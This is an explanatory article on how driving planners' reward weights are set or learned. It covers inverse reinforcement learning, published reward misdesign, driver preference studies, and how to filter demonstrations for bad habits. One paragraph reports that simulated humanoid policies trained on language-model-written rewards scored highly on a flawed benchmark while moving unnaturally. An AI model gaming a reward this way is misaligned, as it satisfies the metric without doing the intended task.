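# Learning the reward of a driving planner from demonstrations and human preferences

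## What a driving planner optimises and why its reward is learned

An automated vehicle's planner is software that decides where the car will go over the next few seconds. It takes a description of the scene (the lanes, the lights, the other vehicles and where they seem to be heading) and produces a trajectory, a path with its timing, usually 4 to 10 seconds long. The car follows the first part of that trajectory, then the planner computes a new one for the changed scene.

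Planners commonly do this in two stages, as Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan (2025) explain in *FLoRA*. They first propose a set of candidate trajectories, then score them, and the car drives the one with the best score. The number of candidates varies widely. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) build on in *Mosaic*, proposes 15 by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three lateral positions: the lane's centre line and one metre to either side. The Volkswagen planner that Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) describe in *Driving with Style* evaluates about 4,000 per planning cycle, including lane changes, swerves and emergency stops.

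The score starts from features, which are measured properties of a trajectory: how much time it loses, how hard it brakes, how close it comes to the car in front. Each feature has a weight that says how much it counts. Multiply each feature by its weight, add up the products, and the result is the cost of the trajectory τ:

$$C(\tau) = w_1 f_1(\tau) + w_2 f_2(\tau) + \dots + w_n f_n(\tau)$$

Reward is cost with its sign reversed, so minimising cost is the same as maximising reward. People who work on planning and control mostly say cost, and people who work on reinforcement learning say reward.

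Take a car that comes up behind a slower one. The planner has three candidates. In A the car hangs back and loses time. In B it follows closely, with a gap somewhat shorter than it should be. In C it brakes late, which shortens the gap further and jolts the passengers. Three features describe the candidates, and with every weight at 1 the costs are these:

| Trajectory | Delay | Shortfall in following gap | Discomfort | Cost |
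|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hangs back | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B, follows closely | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, brakes late | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

So the car drives B. If the weight on the gap is raised to 3, B's cost becomes 3 while A's stays at 2, so the car chooses A and hangs back, even though the road, the candidates and the features haven't changed.

Current planners still contain numbers of this kind. Mosaic scores its candidates on time to collision, progress and comfort with weights of 7, 5 and 2, and divides by their total, so time to collision makes up half of this part of the score. It then multiplies the result by separate scores for collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving against traffic, so a zero on any of these makes the whole score zero. Le Large and colleagues justify the order of the weights on the grounds that time to collision is the most immediate sign of danger and comfort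 is there mainly to break ties. These reasons would equally support other weights in the same order, such as 8, 4 and 1.

### Policies, and three ways to train them

A planner is one kind of policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. Engineers can also train a policy from data or experience, and the main methods differ in whether they use a reward and where it comes from.

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human driving, without recovering a reward. The policy improves with more data and can drive comfortably in ordinary traffic. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the driverless-car company Motional point to two weaknesses of imitation learning: recordings contain few emergencies, and small deviations from human driving add up until the car is in a situation the training data never covered.

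Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximise its total reward over a whole drive. The policy experiences the consequences of its own mistakes, including collisions, and Tomov and colleagues say this makes it drive more safely than a policy trained by imitation. But someone has to specify the reward, which they consider difficult in many of the same ways as writing a good planner by hand.

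Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that human drivers act on some reward and looks for one under which their driving would be a good choice. The planner then uses that reward to score its options. In TreeIRL, a search procedure finds sensible candidate trajectories, and a neural network trained with IRL on 1,360 hours of expert driving picks the most human-like one. Motional compared TreeIRL with other planners in simulation and over more than 500 miles of driving around Las Vegas.

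### Setting the weights by hand

Fan, Kong and colleagues (2018) write that a planner's cost function is usually either supplied by an expert or learned from data through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The expert guesses some weights, runs the planner, watches what the car does, changes a weight and repeats the process. Rosbach and colleagues, whose reward has 12 features, call this work tedious, especially when one set of weights has to produce humanlike driving in every situation. Tomov and colleagues add that the right rules may differ subtly between places or times of day, so the tuning scales poorly.

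The features are hard to combine partly because they have no common unit. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most of the papers they reviewed add the terms without weights, so the balance between terms depends on their scales. Other papers use weights, but Abouelazm and colleagues found no intuitive guidelines for choosing them, and the best weights may change with the manoeuvre. Rules can also have exceptions. Xiong and colleagues note that a car should keep to the speed limit, except perhaps while overtaking. A single fixed weight on speeding can't account for that exception.

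Evidence from outside driving gives some idea of how well competent people tune reward weights by hand. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 RL practitioners to set the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a craft has to touch down on a pad. Five of them saw only the total reward that their weights gave to example clips. They changed the weights about 50 times each, and agents trained with the resulting weights landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a running score for how well their weights agreed with an expert's choices between pairs of clips. They made 44 changes on average, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. The groups are too small to estimate the gap precisely, but 20% is a low success rate after about 50 rounds of tuning.

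In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 RL experts a smaller problem. A creature in a grid world should spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty. Even so, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy departed significantly from what they wanted. They tended to rate each situation by how good it looked on its own, whereas an RL algorithm adds rewards up over time. If quenching thirst earns enough, the best plan is to stay by the water and keep drinking. Booth and colleagues also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their reward to the algorithm or settings they had chosen, so it did worse with others.

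### Rewards in published driving research

Knox, Allievi and colleagues took the closest look at hand-written driving rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021, revised 2022). They gathered 19 publications on RL for driving and examined 10 closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for details that the papers left out. They studied reward misdesign, where a reward ranks behaviour differently from the people it should serve.

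The plainest test by Knox and colleagues compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car stays parked. They presume that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison. The tenth reward could not be tested this way because a collision seems to have been impossible in its task.

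The reward that came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this can happen. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points per km/h of added speed. It deducts 2 points if the car ends up wholly in the other lane and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. Suppose the car crashes at 60 km/h halfway along a 1 km route. It earns 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, then loses 2 for leaving its lane and almost nothing for the damage, which leaves it with 501. The parked car scores 0. A completed drive would earn 1,003, so the crash lowers the score almost entirely because the car misses the last 500 metres.

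That last comparison limits what one should conclude from the result. A policy that can reach its destination still gets the most reward by doing so. The wrong ranking does harm when the policy drives badly or the road is difficult, which is also when staying parked would be sensible.

The two rewards that passed fail a harder test, which asks how likely a crash must be before it is better not to set out. One of them is for crossing junctions. By the estimates of Knox and colleagues it gives −10.1 for a crash, −1 for standing still until time runs out and 0.8 for getting across. Setting out with success probability *p* is exactly as good as standing still when

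$$0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1 - p) = -1$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.83. Under this reward, then, driving beats waiting as long as fewer than about one crossing in six ends in a crash. Over such short crossings that is one collision every 0.11 km. The other reward comes out at about one per kilometre, which makes it the strictest of the nine, and it would still approve a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, on a rough estimate of that driver's record.

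These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, which Knox and colleagues state for each case. One of the seven rewards that failed the first test belongs to a racing video game, and they say real-world safety standards should not apply to it. The study took all of its rewards from published research and did not examine deployed systems, so its counts are not evidence about what companies run on public roads.

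One argument for a light collision penalty is also that, under a heavy one, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn not to drive, and then it stops improving. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but would keep the true penalty fixed as part of the task and lighten only the penalty used in training, raising it as the driving improves.

The rewards in 13 of the 19 publications also had a subtler fault. They encouraged behaviour that usually accompanies good driving but is not its goal, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. RL researchers call this reward shaping. Penalising lane changes, for example, also discourages the car from changing lanes to get away from an erratic driver.

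Eight groups of authors told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their reward weights, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote down a linear reward, trained an agent, and adjusted the weights or the features until they liked how it behaved. The practice is also common outside driving, and in a survey of 24 RL experts by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The method is laborious, and it risks fitting the weights to the scenes, algorithm and length of training that the designer tested, before the reward is used under different conditions.

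Language models can now run much of this loop by writing the reward as code, reading the training results and revising. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods on simulated robots and reports that their rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. But high-scoring policies can still behave unnaturally. On a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two researchers who watched the clips judged all nine unnatural. This is partly a flaw in the benchmark, since simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well.

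### What learning offers, and an objection

If people can drive well but cannot write down the weights that describe good driving, it makes sense to infer the weights from their driving. Rosbach and colleagues compared this approach with an expert's tuning. They started from the expert's weights and fitted new ones to human drives, which moved the planner's chosen trajectories closer to the human's by 22% on average on straight roads and by 4% on curves. The recordings were of static scenes with no other traffic. Some gain is unsurprising because the fitting aims to match the human's driving, and the gain is little evidence of safety.

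Knox and colleagues object that a learned driving reward cannot be fully checked. A full check would compare it with the true utility function, which values every drive as the people it affects would value it. Nobody knows that function for driving, and if somebody did, there would be no need to learn a reward. Knox and colleagues consider blind trust in a learned reward unacceptable in something as dangerous as a car. They also point out that the traditional methods learn only the weights, so a person must still choose the features, though neural networks might remove that need.

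The objection is good, but it doesn't favour hand-written rewards, which lack the same yardstick. It does mean that a learned reward needs evidence from outside the data that produced it. Comparisons such as the one between the crash and the parked car can provide some of that evidence.

In practice, the work goes roughly in this order. Engineers first decide whether the car behind the slower one should follow as people do or as people say a car should. They gather data, usually recordings of human driving, and fit the weights so that the drivers' actual behaviour is a likely choice. Where the recordings cannot settle how A compares with B, they ask people which is better. They then constrain the planner with fixed safety rules, which may exclude a trajectory like C before it is scored. Finally, they test the result, including in conditions the data did not cover.

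## Choosing between how people drive and how they say a car should drive

In the earlier example of a car behind a slower one, the planner follows closely (B) if the weight on the following gap is below 2 and hangs back (A) if it is above. Suppose most drivers follow closely but say an automated car should hang back. More data won't show whether the weight should be above or below 2, because the recordings of their driving and their answers may both be accurate.

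Economists distinguish revealed preference, which is what people's choices imply they value, from stated preference, which is what they say they want. In driving, the speeds, gaps and risks that people accept at the wheel show their revealed preferences. One reason to use these is that drivers bear the consequences of their choices. A driver who leaves a longer gap loses time and one who closes it takes on risk, and a recording captures how that person balanced the two in situations that nobody could describe in an interview. One reason to use stated preferences is that the user of an automated car is a passenger, who may want something different from the car than a driver would. Questions can also reach people who never drive and cover situations that rarely appear in recordings.

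Work on learned driving styles has mostly favored recordings of how people drive over what they say they want from a car. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) lets a user set a car's aggressiveness with a single number, but still assumes that people expect an automated car to drive much as they do.

### Whether people want a car that drives like them

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested that premise on 15 students. Each student drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator, with tasks such as changing lanes around a slow car and turning at a junction. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through some of the same tasks in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive style and a defensive one. They didn't know that one of the four was theirs. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings because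 people in a pilot study had recognised their own jerky steering and braking.

Basu and colleagues scored each style's defensiveness by averaging normalised features such as the time gap to the car in front and the speed at a junction. The styles that participants rated highest were on average significantly more defensive than their own driving (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. The difference in defensiveness was significant on two of the four tasks. On a third, the preferred styles were less defensive than participants' own driving, because several people had driven more cautiously than the defensive car and then preferred that car's style. One of them complained that their own recorded driving left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

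Like that participant, between 46% and 67% of participants on each task failed to recognise their own driving style. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs correlated only modestly with that of their actual style (r = 0.40), but strongly with that of the style they preferred (r = 0.86). On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own. They wanted the car to drive as they thought they drove, although the correlation could also arise in reverse, if people like a ride and then conclude that it must be how they drive.

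This is weak evidence for a finding that later work relies on heavily. Most participants were between 18 and 24, the simulator didn't move, and people could only pick the best of four styles, which may not have included the one they wanted. The significance test also counted each person's choices on different tasks as separate observations, which overstates the evidence from 15 people.

Several later studies had similar results. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), fourteen people drove a motorway route by hand in a moving simulator, then rode it under automation and adjusted the car's behaviour on a screen until it suited them. They settled on automated driving that was slower and smoother than their own, kept closer to the middle of the lane and left longer gaps. Some of that difference may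 come from the controller, since software tends to hold the lane more steadily than a person does, whatever the settings. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, people again misidentified their own style, and they rated their own style well below a passive one.

The main evidence against a gap between how people drive and how they want a car to drive comes from a study on a real road. In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023) had 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drive a stretch of German motorway as they normally would, then drive back in the style they would want from an automated car. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), their normal driving averaged 0.38 and their preferred style for an automated car averaged 0.36, a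 difference well within chance. But the employees still had control of the car when they demonstrated that style, so the method may miss the effect of giving up control, which makes passengers more cautious.

The same people then rode in the passenger seat of a car that obeyed every speed limit and scored about 0.18. Those who drove much like the car rated its comfort 2.26 on a scale from −3 to 3, and those who drove more aggressively rated it 1.83. Of the 42 people, 26 named this style as one they would want, including at least three of the more aggressive drivers. Vasile and colleagues suggest that a car much more defensive than its user may put that user off.

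Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, found stronger signs of this. Their driving function, a copy of one already in production, controls speed but not steering and never exceeds the limit. In a moving simulator, 43 people who regularly use driver assistance overrode it with the pedals or the speed setting for 55% of the driving time. A second version learned from these corrections. Where a driver had used the pedals, it first shifted the start of the correction back along the road to allow for reaction time, then set the new speed halfway between the old one and the driver's:

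$$v_{\text{new}} = \frac{v_{\text{old}} + v_{\text{driver}}}{2}$$

A driver who pushed the car from 80 to 90 km/h would therefore get about 85 on the next run, and could push again. Changes to the speed setting carried over in full. Drivers overrode the car less often, down to 23% of the time, and 40 of the 43 drivers were happier with the learning version's speeds. Everyone drove the fixed version first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

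These results are consistent if people want an automated car to be somewhat more cautious than they are, but not as cautious as engineers or the law might make it. Responsibility probably matters too. The drivers in the study by Schwager and colleagues still had to supervise the car, with their feet by the pedals, whereas Basu's participants could only watch. Reviewers also disagree about what the older studies found. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, write that studies agree that copying the driver has benefits, while Schwager and colleagues cite two studies on each side.

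The choice may also depend on the feature. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng et al., 2022), 24 people experienced a defensive and an aggressive human recording and a machine-learned style. Both thrill-seekers and thrill-avoiders found the defensive recording the most comfortable. Matching a user's own speed could make the ride more comfortable, but matching their sideways jerk, which is how quickly sideways acceleration changes, could make it less comfortable.

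### How safe people say the car must be

Passengers can judge comfort after a few minutes but not crash risk, so researchers have asked about crash risk in surveys. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 873 Americans how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a later British survey of 1,000 people that compared the car with a "competent and careful" driver. TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems* reports a question about public policy instead of personal use.

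| Survey | Condition | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Shariff and colleagues, US | Would ride if the car avoided 10% of the average driver's accidents | 11% |
| Suraci, UK | Would use a car slightly less safe than a competent and careful driver | 3.7% |
| Suraci, UK | Would use it if equally safe | 36.8% |
| Suraci, UK | Would use it if slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Suraci, UK | Would use it if much safer | about 75% |
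| TransportXtra, UK | Would support widespread use if deaths and serious injuries fell by 5% | nearly 75% |

Researchers in China arrived at a stricter standard. According to Insurance Journal (2018), they concluded that self-driving cars would be tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, and broadly acceptable only if they were a hundred times as safe. ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* puts the lower standard at three to five deaths per 100,000, compared with a worldwide rate of 17.4 at the time.

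People accept the existing rate whenever they drive. In the British survey, only 37% put road safety among their top two priorities for transport, behind affordability and equal provision across the country. This may be partly because people underestimate the risk. In 2023, 29,711 people died or suffered serious injuries on UK roads, but respondents' average guess was 11,402.

People also think the risk applies mostly to others. When Shariff and colleagues asked what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as the respondent did, the median answer was 66%. Someone who believes this would need a self-driving car to have 66% fewer accidents than average to match their own driving, so a demand that looks extreme can follow reasonably from a false belief. But that belief can't be the whole explanation. In a further experiment with 1,925 people, telling participants about this bias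 lowered their rating of their own safety by 12 points on a 100-point scale. They then demanded less safety from a human driver, but about as much as before from a self-driving car.

### Where each source misleads

People's driving habits are a poor guide to how they want a car to drive, partly because those habits often reflect something other than preference. A driver who is late for a meeting closes the gap to the car ahead, and a planner that learns from the recording will do the same for a passenger who is in no hurry. Drivers also misjudge their own driving. Someone who thinks they leave a two-second gap but really leaves one second has not knowingly accepted the extra risk, so a planner need not copy the habit. Preferences also depend on feeling in control. Basu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred lower speeds when someone else was driving. Speeding and tailgating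 are also common enough in driving data to need separate treatment.

Survey answers have the opposite weakness, because people who demand a car five times as safe don't have to wait longer for it, pay more or give up a ride. The answers also depend heavily on the wording. Only 11% of the Americans would ride in a car that was 10% safer, yet nearly three quarters of the British sample would support such cars everywhere for a 5% fall in casualties. The surveys differ in country and year, but also in what they asked. The American survey asked people to name their own threshold for a personal risk, while the British one asked whether they would support the cars in return for a public benefit.

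Even careful researchers can write an ambiguous question. In a second survey, Shariff and colleagues explained "10% safer" as a fall in the lifetime risk of death from 1 in 600 to 1 in 660. They then asked what percentage of drivers the car should be safer than. A car safer than 75% of drivers need not have 75% fewer crashes, and respondents may have differed in which they meant. The format of a question can matter too. In *Willingness to take responsibility*, people decided whether to take over from a car about to sacrifice its driver. In the text version of the survey, their decisions were related to whom they thought a car should protect, but the video version showed no clear relation.

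### Whose preference counts

So far the person in the car has done all the choosing. Knox and colleagues list many others with a stake in a driving reward, including pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents, regulators and taxi companies. They expect the right balance between these interests to vary by region, and even for the same car in different settings.

Recordings of driving leave out most of what other road users think of it. If a driver tailgates, the data contain that driver's choice but no objection from the person in front. In the simulator study *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), people shared the road with automated cars that some of them found aggressive. One participant was "much more careful around the green and grey cars, let them go ahead". A passenger in such a car would have noticed only that the trip was quick.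 Cautious cars can also trouble other drivers. Some aggressive drivers in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* found defensive automated cars unpredictable, perhaps because the cars drove so differently from them.

Personalised driving styles give priority to the user, but how much difference this makes depends on what the car learns from. A car that copies the user's manual driving also copies their hurry and misjudgements without their noticing. A setting or a correction made during the ride is better evidence of how they want the car to drive, because they are reacting to the automated car. *Drive My Way* (2026) uses both kinds of evidence in a model that learns a driver's long-term habits and follows instructions about style for the occasion. Human raters judged that it followed such instructions better than two other models did, but those ratings do not measure whether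 users are better off with their habits copied.

Learning from corrections also causes problems. The function that Schwager and colleagues tested learned from accidental pedal presses too, and drivers found it irritating to undo what it had learned. It could also learn to exceed the speed limit, because the algorithm treated a driver who kept pressing the accelerator past a sign as expressing a preference like any other. Owners are entitled to choose how firmly the car brakes for a bend, but it is much harder to justify letting their preferences decide how fast it passes a school.

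### A rule for choosing the target

A workable rule is to choose based on who feels a bad value of the feature, and how soon. Occupants feel a harsh jerk or badly timed acceleration on nearly every trip, so the targets for these features can come from behaviour, preferably that of people who are riding in the car and correcting it. Where the harm is rare or falls on people outside the car, drivers get too little feedback for their habits to be informative, so somebody has to write down a standard. Legal speed, the room a car leaves for pedestrians and cyclists, and the crash risk it may run all need a written standard. The gap to the car ahead needs a public minimum, with personal taste setting the distance above it.

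Engineers can turn a standard for crash risk into a weight with the indifference test that Knox and colleagues applied to published rewards. For the junction reward, which gave 0.8 for getting across and −1 for standing still, suppose the standard says that a crossing is only just worth starting if the probability of a crash is *q*. The crash penalty *L* must then satisfy

$$0.8\,(1 - q) - L\,q = -1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L = \frac{1.8}{q} - 0.8$$

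If *q* were one in a million, *L* would be about 1.8 million, compared with 10.1 in the published reward. Making the standard five times as strict makes the penalty about five times as large, so the disagreement between surveys matters a good deal. The penalty determines only which risks the planner accepts. The crash rate also depends on how well the car estimates those risks.

One objection to the rule is that the same feature can be a matter of taste in one scene and of safety in another. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), people in a moving simulator found brisk braking less comfortable than calm braking on an empty road. With a pedestrian crossing, brisk braking caused the most severe discomfort of all, while discomfort with calm braking hardly changed. The target for braking firmness therefore has to depend on the scene.

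The standard may also be too vague to use. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, in *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, report that this benchmark lacks a clear definition and that people understand it poorly. The department commissioned them to find out what the public thinks, and DG Cities' *Start of new DfT research into public perceptions of automated vehicles* describes workshops with road users of different ages and backgrounds, not only drivers. Workshops give people time to hear the real casualty figures before they answer, which should reduce the ignorance that surveys find, but participants still face no consequences for their answers.

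A strict standard can also defeat its purpose, because drivers who override a law-abiding car for half the journey are not getting the safety it offers. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that introducing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. That is a good reason not to copy the standard straight from a survey, but it does not support copying it from drivers' habits, which produced the casualties in the first place.

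## Collecting demonstrations without copying bad driving habits

Engineers who learn a weight from behaviour have to choose whose behaviour to record, and most recordings of traffic include speeding, short gaps and rolling stops. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) doesn't mark these as faults, because it treats what drivers do often as what they value.

Lee, Isele and colleagues (2022), in *Spatiotemporal Costmap Inference for MPC via Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a cost for motorway driving and explicitly assume that their human demonstrations "show optimal behavior at an expert-level". Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a weaker assumption. They model a driver who considers several trajectories and picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward,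 so better trajectories are more likely. This allows for mistakes, as long as they scatter around what the driver wants.

### How a habit becomes a weight

Take the car behind the slower one again, with only two candidates. Hanging back (A) costs 2, and following closely (B) costs *w*, the weight on the gap. Under the assumption that Huang and colleagues make, the shares of drivers who choose each one satisfy

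$$\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = e^{\,2 - w}$$

If 80% of the recorded drivers follow closely, the ratio is 4 and *w* = 2 − ln 4, or about 0.61. If only 20% do, *w* is about 3.39. With *w* at 0.61, the planner exaggerates the habit. It always drives the trajectory it scores best, so it follows closely every time, although one in five recorded drivers did not.

Collecting more recordings doesn't correct the estimate of *w*. It only narrows the standard error around 0.61, from about 0.25 with 100 recordings to about 0.025 with 10,000. More recordings do reduce random error. If drivers aim for a two-second gap and typically miss by half a second in either direction, the average of 100 independent recordings will usually fall within about 0.05 seconds of two seconds. But if they all mistake one second for two, the average converges on one second, and the error can't be detected from the data.

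A habit can also end up in a weight that seems unrelated to it. In *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2020) fit a planner's weights so that its likely choices stay close to those of human drivers on Beijing motorways. Their efficiency cost falls as average speed rises and their safety cost depends on the distance to other vehicles, but neither includes the speed limit. If the recorded drivers speed, the fit can account for the speeding by giving efficiency more weight, and that weight then applies on every road. Adding a feature for speeding wouldn't remove the habit, but more of it would show up in that feature's weight, which an engineer could notice and raise.

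The method of Lee and colleagues carries a different risk. It maps the cost of each position around the car at each moment, and deliberately assigns a high cost to positions that neither the recorded drivers nor the current model visit. They consider this crucial for safety, and it makes sense for the verge or the oncoming lane. But if hardly anyone leaves a long gap, the method could also assign a high cost to the stretch of road well behind the car in front.

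### How common the habits are

Speeding is too common to treat as noise. According to British Department for Transport statistics for recent years, a little under half of cars exceed the limit on motorways and 30 mph roads in free-flowing traffic, and about one in ten do so on single carriageways with a 60 mph limit.

Tesla's evidence to European regulators incidentally supports the same point. The company wants approval for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while a driver watches. Tesla's *Article 39* describes 708 randomly chosen European samples in which FSD exceeded the speed limit it had detected. In 98% of the high-speed cases, FSD drove no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic. If FSD had detected the limit correctly, the median car in those cases was speeding too. The samples don't show how often traffic speeds in general, because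 Tesla drew them only from moments when FSD was over the limit.

Incomplete stops may be more common still. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) reports that more than 95% of people creep through stop signs, though that figure appears in an account of Tesla's own engineering and is best treated as rough. Short following gaps are harder to classify than either, since no posted limit defines when a gap is too short, and a gap may be short only because another car has just cut in.

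Discarding unusual examples, the usual way of cleaning data, doesn't work when violations are this common. At a stop sign where nearly everybody rolls through, it would remove the drivers who stop.

### Where demonstrations come from

Huang and colleagues use NGSIM, a public dataset of American motorway traffic filmed from above. Drivers in such recordings aren't performing for anyone, so the data show ordinary driving, including its faults. But the cameras follow each car for only a few hundred metres, which is too short to tell whether someone is a habitual tailgater, late for work or recovering from another driver's bad merge.

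A company can avoid much of this by paying trained operators to drive its own cars, as with the expert driving used to train Motional's TreeIRL. It can tell the operators to keep to the speed limit and stop fully, and can check that they do. But this is expensive and hard to scale, and careful professionals get into fewer of the situations most needed for training a planner. Tesla's engineering fleet covered about 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries, while customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with it in 2025. Those miles were automated, so they aren't demonstrations, but any company choosing between employees and customers faces a similar imbalance.

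Customers' cars therefore supply the rare events, but their recordings also contain the customers' driving habits. Tesla says its network learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans", which implies some selection. According to Isaacson, employees graded clips from customers' cars, and Musk told them to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do. That standard is sensible for smoothness but weaker for safety, because passengers give the ratings, and a passenger may well be pleased with a driver who saves a minute by rolling through an empty junction.

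### Filtering and weighting

The simplest remedy is to delete every segment in which the driver broke a rule or came too close to something. Engineers write this filter by hand and apply it to the data instead of the planner. In IRL, filtering can leave *w* with no finite best value. If the filter deletes every recording of B, all the remaining drivers chose A, and each increase in *w* makes the data slightly more likely. The weight keeps growing until something else stops it. In the method of Huang and colleagues, that would be a penalty on large weights, which they include to prevent overfitting. The size of *w* would then depend on the engineer's deletion threshold and the strength of the penalty, and hardly at all on how drivers weigh time against risk.

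That may be right for a speed limit, but filtering also changes which scenes are left. If engineers delete every clip of speeding on a motorway, they lose much of the free-flowing traffic and keep the congestion, so the planner has few examples of joining a fast road.

Filtering can also remove the driving that matters most. Suppose a van cuts in and leaves a gap of 0.6 seconds. The driver eases off, without braking hard enough to alarm the driver behind, and soon restores a two-second gap. A filter that discards any clip with a gap under one second would discard this one, although the driver did everything right. Similarly, a filter that discards clips of drivers crossing a solid line would discard one in which the driver crosses it to avoid a fallen cyclist.

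Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that recordings of experts contain few recoveries. A planner that learns by imitation needs examples of recoveries to correct its own small errors, because recordings of cars already in safe positions don't show how to return to safety.

A better filter would judge how the driver responded to the situation. It would keep a clip in which a short gap grows and drop one in which the driver closes it. This takes more work because a person or program has to decide who caused the short gap, which may depend on what happened in the seconds before the clip starts.

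Engineers can keep every recording but make those of good drivers count for more. With 80% of drivers following closely and 20% hanging back, each recording of a driver hanging back must count about 10.9 times as much as one of a driver following closely for *w*, the weight on the gap, to come out at 3. By choosing that ratio, the engineers have in effect chosen *w* themselves. The weighting also reduces precision, since 1,000 recordings weighted this way are worth about as much as 360 unweighted ones.

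Selecting whole drivers is less arbitrary, because an engineer can judge them on something other than the feature in question, such as their crash record. Huang and colleagues fit a separate reward to each driver as well as one shared by all, and the separate rewards matched people's driving better. Engineers could inspect such rewards and leave out drivers who give safety little weight. However, careful drivers may choose quieter roads and times of day, so a data set built from them could contain too little difficult traffic.

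### Rankings, failures and takeovers

All these remedies assume that the best driving in the data is good enough to copy. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. Its method takes poor demonstrations that someone has ranked from worse to better and trains a reward to give the better ones a higher total. The reward captures what changes as performance improves, so an agent can extend those changes and outperform the best demonstration. On Atari games and simulated robots, agents trained this way often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration.

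This idea is harder to apply to driving than to games because a following gap, unlike a game score, has a sensible upper limit. If the better-ranked drivers leave longer gaps, a reward that extrapolates may favour a gap so long that other cars keep filling it. The ranking also has to come from someone who notices the bad habit. A follow-up method by Brown and colleagues avoids human ranking by copying the demonstrator, adding increasing random noise to the copy, and assuming that noisier versions are worse. In driving, the resulting reward would penalise swerving, but the rankings would contain no information about speeding if the copy speeds at every noise level.

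Failures can provide the missing contrast, and the most natural record of a failure is a takeover by the supervising driver. The takeover shows what the planner was doing and what an expert did instead. The expert's response is often the kind of recovery that ordinary recordings lack.

In *TakeAD* (2025), a policy first learns by imitation, then drives in simulation while an expert takes over when necessary. The policy trains again on the original demonstrations and all the takeovers so far. A second kind of training then uses only the latest takeovers to make the expert's choice more probable and the policy's own choice less probable. Five rounds of this produced 32,974 samples. Yang and colleagues report that the policy's driving score, which combines route completion with infractions, rose from 61.82 to 71.39, and its success rate rose from about 25% to 41%. The policy still drives poorly,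 failing on 59% of test routes. Because the gain comes from both kinds of training, the results don't show how much training against the policy's own choices contributed.

TakeAD adjusts the policy directly instead of learning a reward, but the same pairs could also train a reward. Either way, the method depends on why people take over. In simulation, the expert can step in only for good reasons. On the road, people also override a law-abiding car because they want to go faster, as in the study by Schwager and colleagues. If engineers treated each of those corrections as a failure by the car, the planner would learn from the takeovers the same habit they had filtered out of the demonstrations.

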